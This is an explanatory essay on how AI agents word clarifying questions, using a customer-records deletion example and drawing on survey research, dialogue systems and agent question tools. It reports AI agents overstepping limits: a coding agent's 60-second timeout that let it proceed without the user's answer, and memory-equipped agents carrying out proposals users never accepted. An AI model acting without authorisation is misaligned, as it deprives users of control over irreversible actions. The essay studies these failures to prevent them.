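| Form | "How long should I keep a backup of the deleted records?" | "Should I go back two years or five?" |
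|---|---|---|
| Open question | What would you like done with the old records? | Which records count as old, and what should I do with them? |
| Statement, then question | I'm going to delete the old records. How long should I keep a backup? | I'm going to delete the old records. Should I go back two years or five? |
| Conditional | If you want the old records deleted, how long should I keep a backup? | If you want the old records deleted, should I go back two years or five? |
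| Check first | Do you want me to delete the old records? (If yes, ask about the backup.) | Do you want me to delete the old records? (If yes, ask about the years.) |
| Options with a way out | How long should I keep a backup of the deleted records? Thirty days / A year / Don't delete anything | How many years of records should I delete? Two / Five / Don't delete anything |

The years question gains the most from rewriting, because every version here either mentions the deletion or asks what to do with the records.

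### Open questions and lists

An open question about how to read the request deals with both kinds of premise, because the user supplies what the agent would otherwise have guessed. An open question about a detail doesn't do this. "How far back should I go?" is open, but it leaves out the deletion, just as "two years or five?" did.

An open question also takes the user the most effort, because they have to write an answer instead of picking one. The earlier example counted every question as a loss of 1, so starting with an open question had an expected loss of 1.7, compared with 2.2 for starting with "Should I delete them, or merge and correct them?" If writing an answer takes the user more than one and a half times as much effort as picking one, starting with the two-option question has the lower expected loss.

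Open questions fail when people leave out something they would have agreed with if asked. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe asking Americans what children most need to learn to prepare them for life. When a list of answers included "to think for themselves", 61.5% chose it. Without a list, only 4.6% gave that kind of answer. A user might likewise reply "get them ready for the mailing" and not add that every customer should stay in the database, because that seems obvious. An agent that already planned to delete customers could take this reply as approval.

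A list reminds people of answers they wouldn't have thought of, but it also discourages them from thinking of anything else. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed this in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987) by asking Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Without a list, 2.4% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. When interviewers read those four problems to another group as options and told them they could name a different one, 60% chose one of the four.

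A general invitation to say something else does little to help a user reject the question's premise. It helps even less with "Should I go back two years or five?", where "None of these" looks like a way to ask for three years. The option has to name the premise, as "Don't delete anything" does. A user who hadn't suspected a deletion then learns about it from the list and can reject it with one click.

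Giving users an option to reject the premise may not be enough. Every question in the Moses experiments had a "can't be answered" option, and people still missed about half of the errors. But that option was the same each time and gave no hint of what might be wrong. An option that mentions the deletion should work better, though this is a guess. A list of options can also fail because it lacks the right reading. A user who wants duplicates merged could choose "Don't delete anything", and the agent might then think that the duplicates have to stay too.

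### Stating the plan first

The smallest change that makes a question's premise explicit is to state the premise before asking the question, so that the user can simply deny it. The statement takes a few seconds to read, and a user who agrees with it can go straight to the question.

If a message states a plan and then asks about something else, the user may skim the plan and answer only the question. When Bohus's room-booking system deliberately repeated back what it had understood before asking its next question, callers corrected about half of its mistakes. They corrected 90% when it asked outright whether it had understood correctly.

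The statement should therefore describe what will happen, in words the user would use. Someone in marketing would learn little from "I've interpreted this as a data-retention task", but would be unlikely to mistake "I'm going to permanently remove every customer who hasn't ordered since 2021" for correcting addresses.

The plan also has to appear where the user will see it. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained to Thariq, the engineer who maintains its question tool, that it hid the text before a question, so the user was being asked about a response they had never seen. If an agent states its plan in one message and asks its question in a separate pop-up, a fault like this leaves the user with only "Should I go back two years or five?" It is safer to put the plan inside the question.

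### Checking first

Survey researchers use *filter questions* to find out whether a question applies to someone before asking it. Schuman and Presser tested a similar device, an explicit "no opinion" choice, in a question about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill so obscure that hardly anyone could have had a view on it. About three in ten people gave an opinion when the question didn't include that choice, but only about one in ten did when it was offered.

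Most of the people who had given an opinion were evidently willing to drop it once the question made that easy. But they only had to admit that they didn't know something, while a user has to notice the agent's mistake. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick has argued that "no opinion" options also let people avoid thinking. A "You decide" button creates a similar problem because, though it looks considerate, it hands the choice back to an agent that may have misread the request.

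"Do you want me to delete the old records?" is only about the premise, so the user can hardly miss it. It adds an exchange when the agent was right, and when the agent was wrong, a bare "no" rules out deletion without revealing what the user wants. The user could also say "yes" while taking "old records" to mean leftover duplicates. As with the statement, the question should make the consequence plain, so "Do you want me to remove these customers from the database altogether?" is a better check.

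A conditional can check the premise in the same sentence that asks about the detail, as in "If you want the old records deleted, should I go back two years or five?" This adds only a few words and mentions the deletion, but it is easy to answer badly. The question contains no false statement to alert a user who doesn't want a deletion, so they have to notice that the condition doesn't apply and then say so. If they read only the second half and reply "five", the agent has learned at most that they would choose five years if they wanted a deletion, and it could easily overlook the "if".

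A better way to save an exchange is to ask both questions in one message: "Do you want me to delete the old records? If so, how long should I keep a backup?" Suppose that 90% of users who don't want a deletion say so, as callers did when the room-booking system asked outright. With the earlier costs, where a wrong action is a loss of 10 and there is a 30% chance that the user wants something else, the expected cost is:

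1 + 0.30 × 0.10 × 10 = 1.3

That is less than the 1.7 for asking an open question and then, if necessary, the backup question. The 90% figure comes from telephone calls about misheard times and dates, so it may be too optimistic here. The double question can also fail if someone replies "thirty days" and skips the first half.

The years question works particularly well when worded this way, because the agent needs a date on either reading. It can ask, "Should I delete the old records, or merge and correct them? And should I go back two years or five?" and get two useful answers from one interruption.

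### Explaining what the question means

Survey interviewers face a similar problem. They traditionally read each question exactly as written and refuse to explain it, so that everyone hears the same thing. If a respondent asks whether babysitting for several families counts as more than one job, the interviewer says something like "Whatever it means to you." The alternative, *conversational interviewing*, is to read the question and then say whatever it takes to make sure the respondent understands it as intended.

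*Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) compared traditional and conversational interviews. Professional interviewers called 227 Americans twice, about a week apart, and asked the same ten questions about their homes and recent purchases. The first interview was traditional for everyone, and the second was traditional for 118 people and conversational for the other 109.

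People changed 21.8% of their answers when the second interview was conversational, compared with 11.0% when it was another traditional one. The changes seem to have been improvements, since 95% of the purchases people listed in conversational interviews fitted the survey's official definitions, versus 57% in traditional ones.

One respondent told the first interviewer that five people lived in their home, then mentioned a sister who was at college and lived there during the summer. The interviewer let the respondent decide whether to count her, and recorded five. The second interviewer also heard "five", but explained that the survey didn't count anyone who was away at school, and the respondent changed the answer to four. The first "five" was an honest answer to a question that seemed clear, much like the user's "five" about the years.

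In the transcribed conversational interviews, respondents explicitly asked for clarification on only 6 of 165 questions, even though the interviewers had encouraged them to ask. The interviewers clarified 143 questions, nearly always without a request. An agent therefore can't expect users to ask what it means by "go back" and has to explain without waiting for them to ask.

Better wording alone wouldn't have solved the problem. The government agencies behind the survey had already pretested all ten questions, and people still misunderstood them in many ways. Their misunderstandings of "furniture" involved 23 of the 26 parts of its official definition. Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) argue that fixed wording may make people's interpretations less uniform, and they apply the argument to computer systems as well as interviewers. A developer who gives an agent a few approved question templates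 can expect the same difficulty.

Explanations help most when the person's situation fits the question badly. In an earlier laboratory study, from 1997, Schober and Conrad had people answer survey questions about fictional characters. One question was whether a character had more than one job. When the character babysat for one family, nearly everyone answered correctly in either kind of interview. When the character babysat for several, conversational interviewing made answers almost 60% more accurate. But conversational interviews took more than three times as long, so an agent shouldn't explain every question. It should explain only those whose answer would lead to different actions under different readings, which step 4 of the earlier check identifies.

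The conversational interviewers in the telephone study also warned people that the official definitions might differ from their own, so some of the benefit may have come from the warning. More importantly, the interviewers had the right definitions, whereas an agent may have misread the request. Explaining the question still works, because it lets the user correct the agent's misunderstanding rather than their own. For example, "By 'go back' I mean delete the records from those years" is very useful even when the plan is wrong, because the user can see the mistake and correct it.

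### The case for specific questions

In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse and colleagues found that when people haven't heard or understood something in ordinary conversation, they ask the most specific question they can. This held across the twelve languages studied. The listener can say "Huh?", ask about one part with "Who?", or offer a guess to confirm, such as "You mean Anna?" A more specific question takes the listener more effort but saves the speaker some, since "Huh?" usually means repeating the whole thing, while "You mean Anna?" needs only a yes or no.

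By that standard, "Should I go back two years or five?" looks like an ideal question. The agent has done the preparatory work and left the user with one small choice, which will appeal to anyone who has had to answer a string of vague questions from an assistant.

The advice holds when the person asking knows which part they didn't understand. Someone who asks "Who?" knows they missed a name. The customer-records agent treats a date as the only thing missing, so if it follows the advice, it will ask a very precise question about the date. As it goes further with its misreading, its questions become more specific and reveal less about how it has interpreted the job.

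But "You mean delete them?" is just as specific, and it's the safest short question the agent could ask. Like "You mean Anna?", it shows the speaker how the listener understood them. So the agent can follow the human preference for specific questions, provided it states its reading of the request before asking about dates and backups.

### Claude Code's question tool

Many agents now ask questions through a dedicated tool that shows the user a card with buttons. Claude Code's is called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, each use of the tool can contain one to four questions, and each question needs:

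- the text of the question
- a heading of up to 12 characters
- two to four options, each with a short label and a description
- a setting for whether the user can choose more than one option

The model writes all of this itself. According to the documentation, developers should add an "Other" choice that lets users type their own answer. According to a description of the tool written for the model and quoted by the programming education site egghead, users will always be able to select "Other".

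Because the tool requires options, the model can't use it to ask a purely open question. To put "What would you like done with the old records?" on a card, it must suggest at least two answers, although it can still ask the question in an ordinary message. Some other tools allow open questions. In LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION* describes a tool that also accepts questions with a plain text box. In OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, the instructions in *Feat: add isOther to question returned by request user input tool* tell the model to leave out the options when a question is free-form. By contrast, the prompt in IntentRL, a method for training agents to clarify what users want, calls for two or three choices.

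The option descriptions are the most useful part of the format for exposing a premise. On a card that asks "Should I go back two years or five?", the label "Five years" doesn't show what the assistant would do, but its description could read "Permanently deletes five years of customer records". The user would then see the premise right next to the button. A description such as "More thorough" would leave it hidden.

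"Other" works reasonably well for someone who has noticed the mistake. The user reads "deleted records", selects "Other" and types "I don't want anything deleted." The application stores that text as the answer to the question about backups, but a capable model should understand it. "Other" helps much less if the user hasn't noticed the mistake. Under "two years or five?" it prompts them to type another number, and Schuman and Scott's result suggests that most people won't consider answers outside the list.

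Some users find even this way of objecting a nuisance. One told Thariq that cancelling a question takes an extra action and another step in the conversation, and asked for a way to turn the cards off. Another said they regularly ask Claude to use the cards because they are easier than questions in plain text. Both are right about the effort involved. Because the cards make answering easier, they increase the difference in effort between answering a question and rejecting it.

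A November 2026 version of the documentation describes a better option. An application can let the user dismiss the whole card and type a general reply, which Anthropic describes as one "that isn't an answer to any specific question". Claude then receives that reply instead of a list of answers. This suits a user who thinks the agent is asking about the wrong thing, but developers have to build it into their applications, and the user still has to notice that something is wrong.

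Recommending an option makes matters worse when the agent has misread the request. The Codex instructions tell the model to put its recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to the label. This helps a user who doesn't know which database to choose. But on the years question, "Five years (Recommended)" suggests that the agent has looked into the matter and that five is the sensible choice, when it has only worked out the best cut-off for a deletion the user didn't want.

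Putting several questions on one card also needs care, because the model writes them all before it receives any answers, and Anthropic's sample code presents each one in turn regardless of the previous answer. Asking whether to delete or correct the records and then how far back to go works well, because the second answer is useful whether the user chooses to delete or correct. If the second question is instead about backups of deleted records, it makes no sense to a user who has just chosen "correct", and they may wonder whether the agent took their answer into account.

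The sample code also has a smaller problem. It numbers the options and treats a typed number as a menu choice. If the screen shows "1. Two years" and "2. Five years", a user who types "2" to mean two years gets five.

### When nobody answers

For two days in July 2026, Claude Code users could lose their chance to object to a question, however carefully the agent worded it. *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (nocode.tech, 2026) summarises an investigation by the developer Olaf Alders. In version 2.1.198, released on 1 July, a question left unanswered for 60 seconds returned a message to the model that the user might be away, with the instruction "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far."

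The countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, so for the first 40 the card looked as if it would wait. If someone answered part of a card and stepped away, the timer submitted those answers and the model had to guess the rest. The timer didn't apply to the separate prompts that ask permission to run a command. But some teams turn those prompts off or approve certain commands in advance, and for them a question could be the last chance to catch a misreading before it affected the database.

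Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour on 2 July in GitHub issue 73125, which received 384 thumbs-ups and 143 comments. The Anthropic (2026) changelog has no entry about the timer for 1 July. According to its 3 July entry, question dialogs will "no longer auto-continue by default".

Thariq apologised on the forum Hacker News and explained that users had complained about questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Feedback inside the company had been good, but Thariq agreed that the timer should have been optional from the start and listed in the changelog. Thariq hadn't intended the tool as a safety gate, but recognised that some users relied on it as one.

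The timeout responded to a real complaint. One commenter described leaving a project to run for hours and coming back to find that Claude had asked a question near the beginning and done nothing since. But a timeout works badly when the question rests on a misreading, because the agent is told to use its best judgement, and that same judgement produced the misreading. If the agent had asked "Do you want me to delete the old records?" and got no reply, the context it had to go on would be its own notes about deleting them.

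The timer is still available as a setting. In *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code*, Tsukuboshi (2026) explains that it is off by default and that users can set a limit such as 60 seconds or five minutes. When time runs out, the tool takes whichever option is selected. If that is the recommended one, the agent has accepted its own recommendation. It is safer to have the agent list the harmless option first, which for the customer records is "Don't delete anything yet".

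Anthropic has since tightened some related behaviour. From 8 July, notifications about background tasks include an explicit statement that no human has replied, so that the model doesn't act on an approval it made up. In November, the company stopped outside applications from using an undocumented field to set a timeout when they return an answer.

Other coding agents have had similar trouble. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) describes an optional field in Codex that lets an application resolve a question automatically after a set time, and explains how to remove it. In Cursor, the cause was a bug. A user reported in April 2026 that the agent was receiving unanswered questions marked as skipped (*`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*), and the company confirmed this. The user got around the bug by telling the agent to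 ignore the skip message, ask again in plain text and stop working until they replied.

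## Telling from the reply whether the premise was wrong

When the user replies, the agent has to judge whether the reply supports its reading of the request. "I never wanted anything deleted" shows that the agent misread the request, but most replies are less clear.

The most detailed research on such replies comes from older telephone systems, which misrecognized speech so often that they had to keep checking their interpretation with callers. *Explicit verification* means asking outright, as in "So you want to go to Utrecht?" *Implicit verification* means including the interpretation in the next question, as in "When do you want to go to Utrecht?" If the caller wants to go somewhere else, the wording of the second question contains a mistaken premise, like that of the backup question.

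### The caller who wanted to go to Reuver

*Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) examines how people replied to two Dutch systems that gave train times. One caller asked to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the system asked on what day they wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum. The caller replied that they wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver at eight o'clock, without giving a day or mentioning Winsum.

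The system then asked what day the caller wanted to go to Utrecht at eight in the morning. The caller said no, they wanted to go to Reuver at eight in the evening. The system kept Utrecht and the morning, added a date, and asked which station they were leaving from. The caller repeated the whole request. The system then asked outright whether they wanted to go to Zutphen. They said no and repeated the request again, and the system went back to its opening question. The caller eventually got the train times.

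Four of the system's questions named a wrong station. This caller objected each time but said "no" only twice, so a system that checked only for the word "no" would have missed half of the objections.

Twenty people each looked up three journeys on each system, which produced 120 calls. One system mostly used implicit verification and the other used only explicit verification. The calls contained 487 verification questions with replies. The researchers set 44 of these pairs aside and compared the other 443:

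| | Explicit, system right | Explicit, system wrong | Implicit, system right | Implicit, system wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 211 | 116 | 87 | 29 |
| Average words in the reply | 1.68 | 3.44 | 3.21 | 7.12 |
| Reply contained "no" or similar | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Reply corrected something | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Reply repeated earlier information | 8.5% | 23.9% | 2.4% | 61% |
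| Reply gave new information | 11.4% | 12.4% | 53.6% | 36.5% |

After a faulty implicit verification, people used more than twice as many words as after a correct one. Only 15.4% of their replies contained a "no", but 92.3% corrected something, usually by just giving the right information.

Some of the faulty questions came from mishearing and others from a wrong assumption, such as that the caller wanted to travel that day. Callers reacted to both in much the same way. This makes the study more relevant to agents, which read typed requests accurately but often assume too much.

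### Why 92.3% is too high

The 44 pairs that Krahmer and colleagues excluded included cases where the caller accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose. In the others, the system interrupted the caller, or the caller asked about something else, such as using a discount card. Excluding these pairs made sense for a study of how people signal a problem. But a caller who accepts the wrong station is like a user who answers the backup question with "thirty days". The 92.3% figure therefore covers only callers who didn't accept the mistake.

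The paper doesn't report how many callers accepted a mistake, but a limit can be worked out from its other figures. The researchers also trained a program to detect faulty questions, using all 487 pairs and counting accepted mistakes as "no mistake". Of the 332 pairs in that group, 298 came from the main analysis, so at most 34 were accepted mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, since *The Dual of Denial*, a companion paper by Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues on the same calls, describes accepted errors as "highly infrequent".

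There were also only 29 faulty implicit verifications. Three seem to have received no spoken reply, and the 92.3% correction rate matches 24 corrections among the other 26. Including the three silent callers lowers the rate to 24 of 29, or 83%. If all 34 possible accepted mistakes had also followed implicit verification, the rate would be 24 of 63, or 38%. The real rate is between 38% and 83%, probably closer to 83%.

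The same omission affects what the researchers concluded when callers made no correction. Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues wrote in an earlier report on the study, *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, that if a caller doesn't correct an implicit verification, the information is very likely right. This held 98% of the time in their data, but they had already removed the callers who accepted a mistake, so the figure could hardly have been low.

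### Treating silence as a yes

Some systems treated a caller's failure to object as confirmation. RoomLine, the room-booking system that Bohus studied, raised its confidence in a value to 0.95 if the caller didn't object when it repeated the value. RavenClaw, the framework that RoomLine ran on, allowed no higher score, and gave the same one when a caller said "yes" to an explicit verification.

RoomLine used implicit verification for values that scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A start time that was barely more likely than not to be right could therefore become nearly certain because the caller went on to say when the meeting would end.

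Bohus sorted callers' replies by whether they contained a "yes", a "no" or neither:

| Verification | Yes | No | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, system right | 94% | 0% | 5% |
| Explicit, system wrong | 1% | 72% | 27% |
| Implicit, system right | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| Implicit, system wrong | 6% | 33% | 61% |

After implicit verification, about six in ten replies contained neither "yes" nor "no", whether the system was right or wrong. A "no" was not a reliable sign of an error either, since about a third of the "no" replies came when the system had the value right. Some of these callers were probably just answering the next question. After a wrong explicit verification, callers who said neither word mostly repeated the right value, though some ignored the question and tried to move on.

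RavenClaw's rule also made no allowance for callers who let a mistake pass because it didn't affect their booking.

Agents with long-term memory can make a similar mistake. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on pairs of conversations in which an assistant proposed a standing arrangement, such as declining all future sales pitches. In one version the user agreed, and in the other the user moved on without responding. When a sales pitch arrived weeks later, the agent should have declined it in the first case and asked the user in the second. Across four models and several memory systems, agents got both cases right in at most 23% of pairs.

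Some of those failures were needless questions, but agents also acted without permission. The model Qwen3.8-Flash, with a memory system called Mem0, carried out 26% of the proposals that users had ignored. This rose to 53% when the researchers added the text of the proposals without saying whether the user had agreed. Stating which proposals the user had accepted raised the share of pairs that Qwen got completely right from 9% to 34%.

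### How much an uncorrected reply is worth

The earlier estimates for an agent that is 70% sure of a deletion follow a general formula. Out of 1,000 users, 700 want a deletion, and some share, s, of the other 300 will answer without objecting. The agent therefore gets 700 + 300s uncorrected replies, of which 700 come from users it understood. If p is the chance that the reading was right before the agent asked:

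chance that the reading is right after an uncorrected reply = p / (p + (1 − p) × s)

For p = 0.70, this gives:

| Share of misread users who don't object (s) | Where the figure comes from | Chance that the reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | RoomLine's callers after explicit verification | 0.96 |
| 0.43 | Replies after a wrong plan, from a study covered under testing agents | 0.84 |
| 1 | A premise behind the question | 0.70 |

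In the last row, the answer to "Should I go back two years or five?" doesn't change how sure the agent is of its reading of the request.

Bohus's counts show how far off RavenClaw's rule was. These percentages follow from them:

| How RoomLine presented a value | Right beforehand | Wrong values that callers didn't correct | Right when callers didn't correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked outright | 81% | 10% | 98% |
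| Repeated it deliberately | 71% | 52% | 82% |
| Happened to mention it | 86% | 70% | 89% |

A score of 0.95 was reasonable after an outright question, but much too high after the system had only repeated the value. If we treat the scores as probabilities, raising a value from 0.5 to 0.95 makes sense only if callers leave about 5% of mistakes uncorrected, but they left 52% uncorrected.

Whether 84% is good enough depends on what the agent is about to do. In the earlier example, where a wrong action was ten times as bad as an interruption, another question was worthwhile if the chance of a misreading was above 10%. After the reply "thirty days", with s at 0.43, the chance is still 16%, so the agent should ask what the user wants done with the records. It could skip the question only if fewer than about 26% of misread users failed to object. If a wrong deletion were a hundred times as bad as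 an interruption, that share would have to be below about 2%.

Several direct answers in a row aren't much better evidence than one, because a user who missed the word "deleted" once may well miss it again. If an agent asked three questions that mentioned the deletion and treated the answers as independent, the formula would raise its confidence in the premise from 70% to 97%. If the same users miss the word every time, the figure stays at 84% however many questions the agent asks. Later silence is also weak evidence, because in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered an assistant's questions wrote fewer follow-up requests.

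The formula also assumes that users don't object when the agent is right. This was nearly true of RoomLine, where callers "corrected" only 2 of the 554 correct values that it deliberately repeated. It is less true of chatbots. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) looked at typed conversations in which the assistant disagreed with the user. Real users pushed back 23.8% of the time when the assistant was wrong and 19.3% when it was right. A model judged who was right.

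If f is the chance that a user objects to a correct reading, the formula becomes:

p × (1 − f) / (p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × s)

At the rates in that study, s is 0.762 and f is 0.193, so a lack of pushback would raise the agent's confidence from 70% to only 71%. Users should do better when the question is about their own request, but we can't assume that they will object as reliably as RoomLine's callers did to an outright question.

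### Learning from past replies

The learned model that Bohus built to replace RavenClaw's rule cut the error rate after implicit verification from 26.1% to 14.0%. It used the system's prior confidence as well as the caller's words.

Typed replies may not solve most of the problem, even though an agent doesn't have to recognise speech. Bohus tested a similar case by applying a simple rule to perfect transcripts of the replies. Under this rule, a value counted as right unless the caller said something like "no" or gave a different value. The rule was wrong 18.3% of the time after implicit verification, partly because many callers hadn't corrected the mistake. The learned model did better even though it worked from error-prone speech recognition.

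In a trial with 40 non-native English speakers, callers completed 81.3% of their bookings with the learned model and 73.7% with the old rule. The difference was statistically significant only after Bohus accounted for how badly the system had misheard each caller.

An agent's developer could build something similar from records of past jobs. If users who said "clean up" had often wanted corrections, the agent would start out less confident that the user wanted anything deleted, and a reply of "five" wouldn't make it more confident.

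### Signs to watch for in typed replies

Some users will sense that something is wrong without saying so outright. Here are four signs that an agent could look for, with examples of how someone might reply to the backup question:

| Sign | Example | Tested in speech? | Tested in text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the request | "I just need the old records cleaned up by Friday." | Yes | Yes, but in replies to an assistant's answers or actions |
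| Answering something else | "Nobody should get two letters." | Partly | Not for clarifying questions |
| Leaving it to the agent | "Whatever you think." | No | No |
| Unusual length | "Thirty days I suppose, though sales still phones most of these people." | Yes | No |

The best-supported sign that the question's premise was wrong is that the user restates the request. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* treats restating as a sign that the model has failed to understand the user. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, includes a session in which a user asked for changes to a README file, the document that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

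There is also evidence that such follow-ups help models fix their mistakes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected typed messages in which users restated a request, corrected the assistant, objected without correcting it, or asked for clarification. They had a larger and a smaller model revise the original responses with and without these messages. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the message and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% with the message and 26% without it.

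These results combine all four kinds of message, and a model judged whether each problem was fixed. Its judgements agreed only weakly with a person's on the real conversations. The researchers also filtered out messages that reflected one person's wishes, such as a user's follow-up that the pasta recipe they had asked for should be vegan. An agent's misreading often concerns that sort of wish. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which sorts messages in nearly the same way, is more sceptical and describes this feedback in its title as a noisy learning signal.

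An agent could easily mistake a restated request for approval. "I just need the old records cleaned up by Friday" sounds like encouragement if the agent thinks that cleaning up means deleting. The designers of Dialogos, an older railway phone system, faced the same problem. *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* gives an example in which the system asks a yes-or-no question to check what it heard, and the caller replies with a positive statement that means "no". To interpret the reply correctly, the system has to detect that the caller repeated the request instead of answering the question.

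Answering something other than the question asked is a sign of trouble in ordinary conversation too. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) summarises the standard account, in which one person speaks, the other's response shows how they understood it, and the first person can then correct them. The user's reply to a clarifying question is therefore a natural place for a correction. But the question has to show how the agent understood the request, and "Should I go back two years or five?" doesn't show enough.

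In the Dutch train calls, callers gave new information less often in reply to implicit verification when the system was wrong. Callers were also silent more often, though there were only nine silences in the whole study. A typed reply that doesn't address the question is probably worth following up, but nobody seems to have measured how often such a reply means an agent has misread the request.

"Whatever you think" is harder to interpret. It could come from someone who trusts the agent, or from someone who can't see why there would be a backup and doesn't want to ask. The feedback categories in the studies of typed chats don't include it. The safest approach is to treat it as no evidence about whether the agent read the request correctly. The user has let the agent choose how long to keep a backup, but hasn't said that anything should be deleted.

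In speech, a long reply was a useful but limited sign of a mistake. After implicit verification, 86% of replies longer than eight words followed a mistake, but only 23% of mistakes drew a reply that long. Typed messages vary so much in length between people that eight words would be a poor cut-off. It would make more sense to compare a reply with the user's own earlier messages. On a card with buttons, the nearest equivalent to a long reply may be choosing "Other" and typing something when one of the options would have been quicker.

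Some signs don't carry over from speech to text. In *The Dual of Denial*, Krahmer and colleagues compared callers who said "no" to reject a mistake with callers who said "no" to an ordinary question, such as whether to repeat the train times. When there was a mistake, the "no" tended to last longer, come after a longer pause and end on a rising tone. Listeners were very good at telling the two apart from hearing the word alone, but in text they look identical. If an agent asks, "Should I keep a backup of the deleted records?" and the user types "no", the user could be rejecting the backup or the deletion, so the agent should ask which they meant.

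A more general approach is to take each reading in turn and ask how likely a user who meant it would be to send this reply. Suppose the user answers the question about years with "Five, and some of them have moved twice." The number fits either reading, but people's moves matter much more to someone who wants addresses corrected. If such a user were ten times as likely to add that remark, an agent that was 70% sure of deletion should now be only about 19% sure:

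0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.19

The factor of ten is invented, but the comparison can expose even a premise behind the question, provided the user replies with more than the number. The agent must also have thought of the other reading, so a second model that hasn't seen its plan would probably help here too.

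## What the answer authorises, and how to repair a confirmed mistake

Suppose the user answers "five" and the agent deletes five years of customer records. The user complains, and the agent's developer points to the clear question and clear answer in the log. Did the user agree to the deletion?

Philosophers and lawyers have several accounts of what people agree to when they answer a question. Answering "five" doesn't give permission to delete anything under any of them. The developer has a better case if the user answered "thirty days" to the backup question, because that question at least mentioned deleted records.

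### Four accounts of agreement

The developer's best argument comes from argumentation theory, where Walton (1999), in *The Fallacy of Many Questions*, holds that any direct answer commits the respondent to the question's presuppositions. On this view, "thirty days" commits the user to a deletion, while "five" commits them only to a starting date.

But people can take back a commitment of this kind, and Walton calls a loaded question fallacious when someone uses it to make that difficult. In one case, a police investigator asked a young man with an intellectual disability where he had hidden a murder weapon, "in the field or the chimney?" He said the chimney, choosing one of the options to please the investigator. The police found nothing there, and later learned that he hadn't been near the scene. Walton objects that such questions prevent people from answering in a proper order and so showing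 what they really accept. An agent that asks about backups before asking what to do with the records makes the same mistake, though unintentionally.

Pilgram and Polcar (2007), in *Questioning the fallacy of many questions*, criticise Walton's definition of the fallacy and suggest that a rival definition may work better. Under that definition, the questioner is at fault for presenting something as already agreed when it isn't. This fits the agent's case, because an agent can make that mistake without trying to trap anyone. It also explains why the backup question would be fine if the user had asked for a deletion.

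The second account is Stalnaker's, on which accepting something means treating it as true for some reason, perhaps only for a while. People accept things for the sake of argument, or to plan for something that may never happen. A user could answer "thirty days" in this way, meaning that if anything gets deleted, the agent should keep a copy for a month. The answer lets the conversation continue, but the user hasn't thereby decided to delete customers.

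A user who says "five" hasn't accepted a deletion even in this weak sense, because people can't accept an assumption they can't identify. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice gestures towards a group and says "she is the senior senator from California", but Bob can't see which woman she means, so he can't go along with her assumption about who "she" is. Bob at least knows he has missed something, while a user who reads "Should I go back two years or five?" doesn't realise that the question assumes a deletion.

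The ethics of consent sets a higher standard, because on the usual view permission depends on understanding what you are agreeing to. A patient who agrees to surgery on the left knee hasn't agreed to surgery on the right one, even if they signed a form on which a clerk had ticked the wrong box. Not every mistake cancels consent, and a patient who chose the hospital because of a false rumour about its food has still consented to the operation. But whether customers stay in the database is central to what the agent is about to do, so "thirty days" counts as consent only if the user understood which records would be deleted, and "five" isn't consent to a deletion at all.

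In court, a lawyer can object that a question "assumes facts not in evidence", and if the judge agrees, the questioner has to establish the fact first. Lander University's *Fallacy of Complex Question; Fallacy of Many Questions; Loaded Question* similarly defines a complex question as one that assumes something untrue, not granted in context or "not given in evidence". The backup question would fail this test, since nobody had established that the user wanted a deletion. The years question would pass, but a lawyer could not treat the answer as an admission that the witness wanted a deletion.

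A witness also has a lawyer listening for bad questions, but a user has no one else to catch them. A checker that has to quote the user's request, as suggested earlier, can help.

| Account | "Thirty days" | "Five" | What to do before an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Commits the user to a deletion, but they can take it back | Commits them only to a starting date | Ask the reading question first, and leave time for second thoughts |
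| Acceptance | May accept the deletion only for the sake of the conversation | Gives them no deletion to accept | Ask about the action itself |
| Consent | Counts only if they understood what would disappear | Isn't consent to a deletion | Say what will be lost, in plain words |
| Courtroom objection | Answers an improper question | Answers a proper question, but is no evidence of a request to delete | Find the user's own words asking for the action |

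### Does the user share the responsibility?

The objection that users should read what they are asked has some force for the backup question, which contains the word "deleted". Courts often hold people to contracts they signed without reading, because others need to be able to rely on a signature. The objection has no force for the years question, because that question doesn't mention the deletion.

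Even for the backup question, the comparison with contracts is weaker than it looks. A contract states its terms, but the phrase "the deleted records" mentions the most important term only in passing. Courts are also less willing to enforce a contract when one side knew, or should have known, that the other was mistaken. An agent can check what the user meant in a few seconds, so it has little excuse for relying on a doubtful answer.

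The reply also confuses blame with permission. Suppose a neighbour misreads your hastily written note and cuts down your apple tree. You may deserve some of the blame, but you didn't give them permission to cut it down. Similarly, a careless user may share the blame for lost records without having authorised the deletion. A developer can reasonably ask users to read carefully, but shouldn't design an agent that is safe only if they do.

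### Naming the action first

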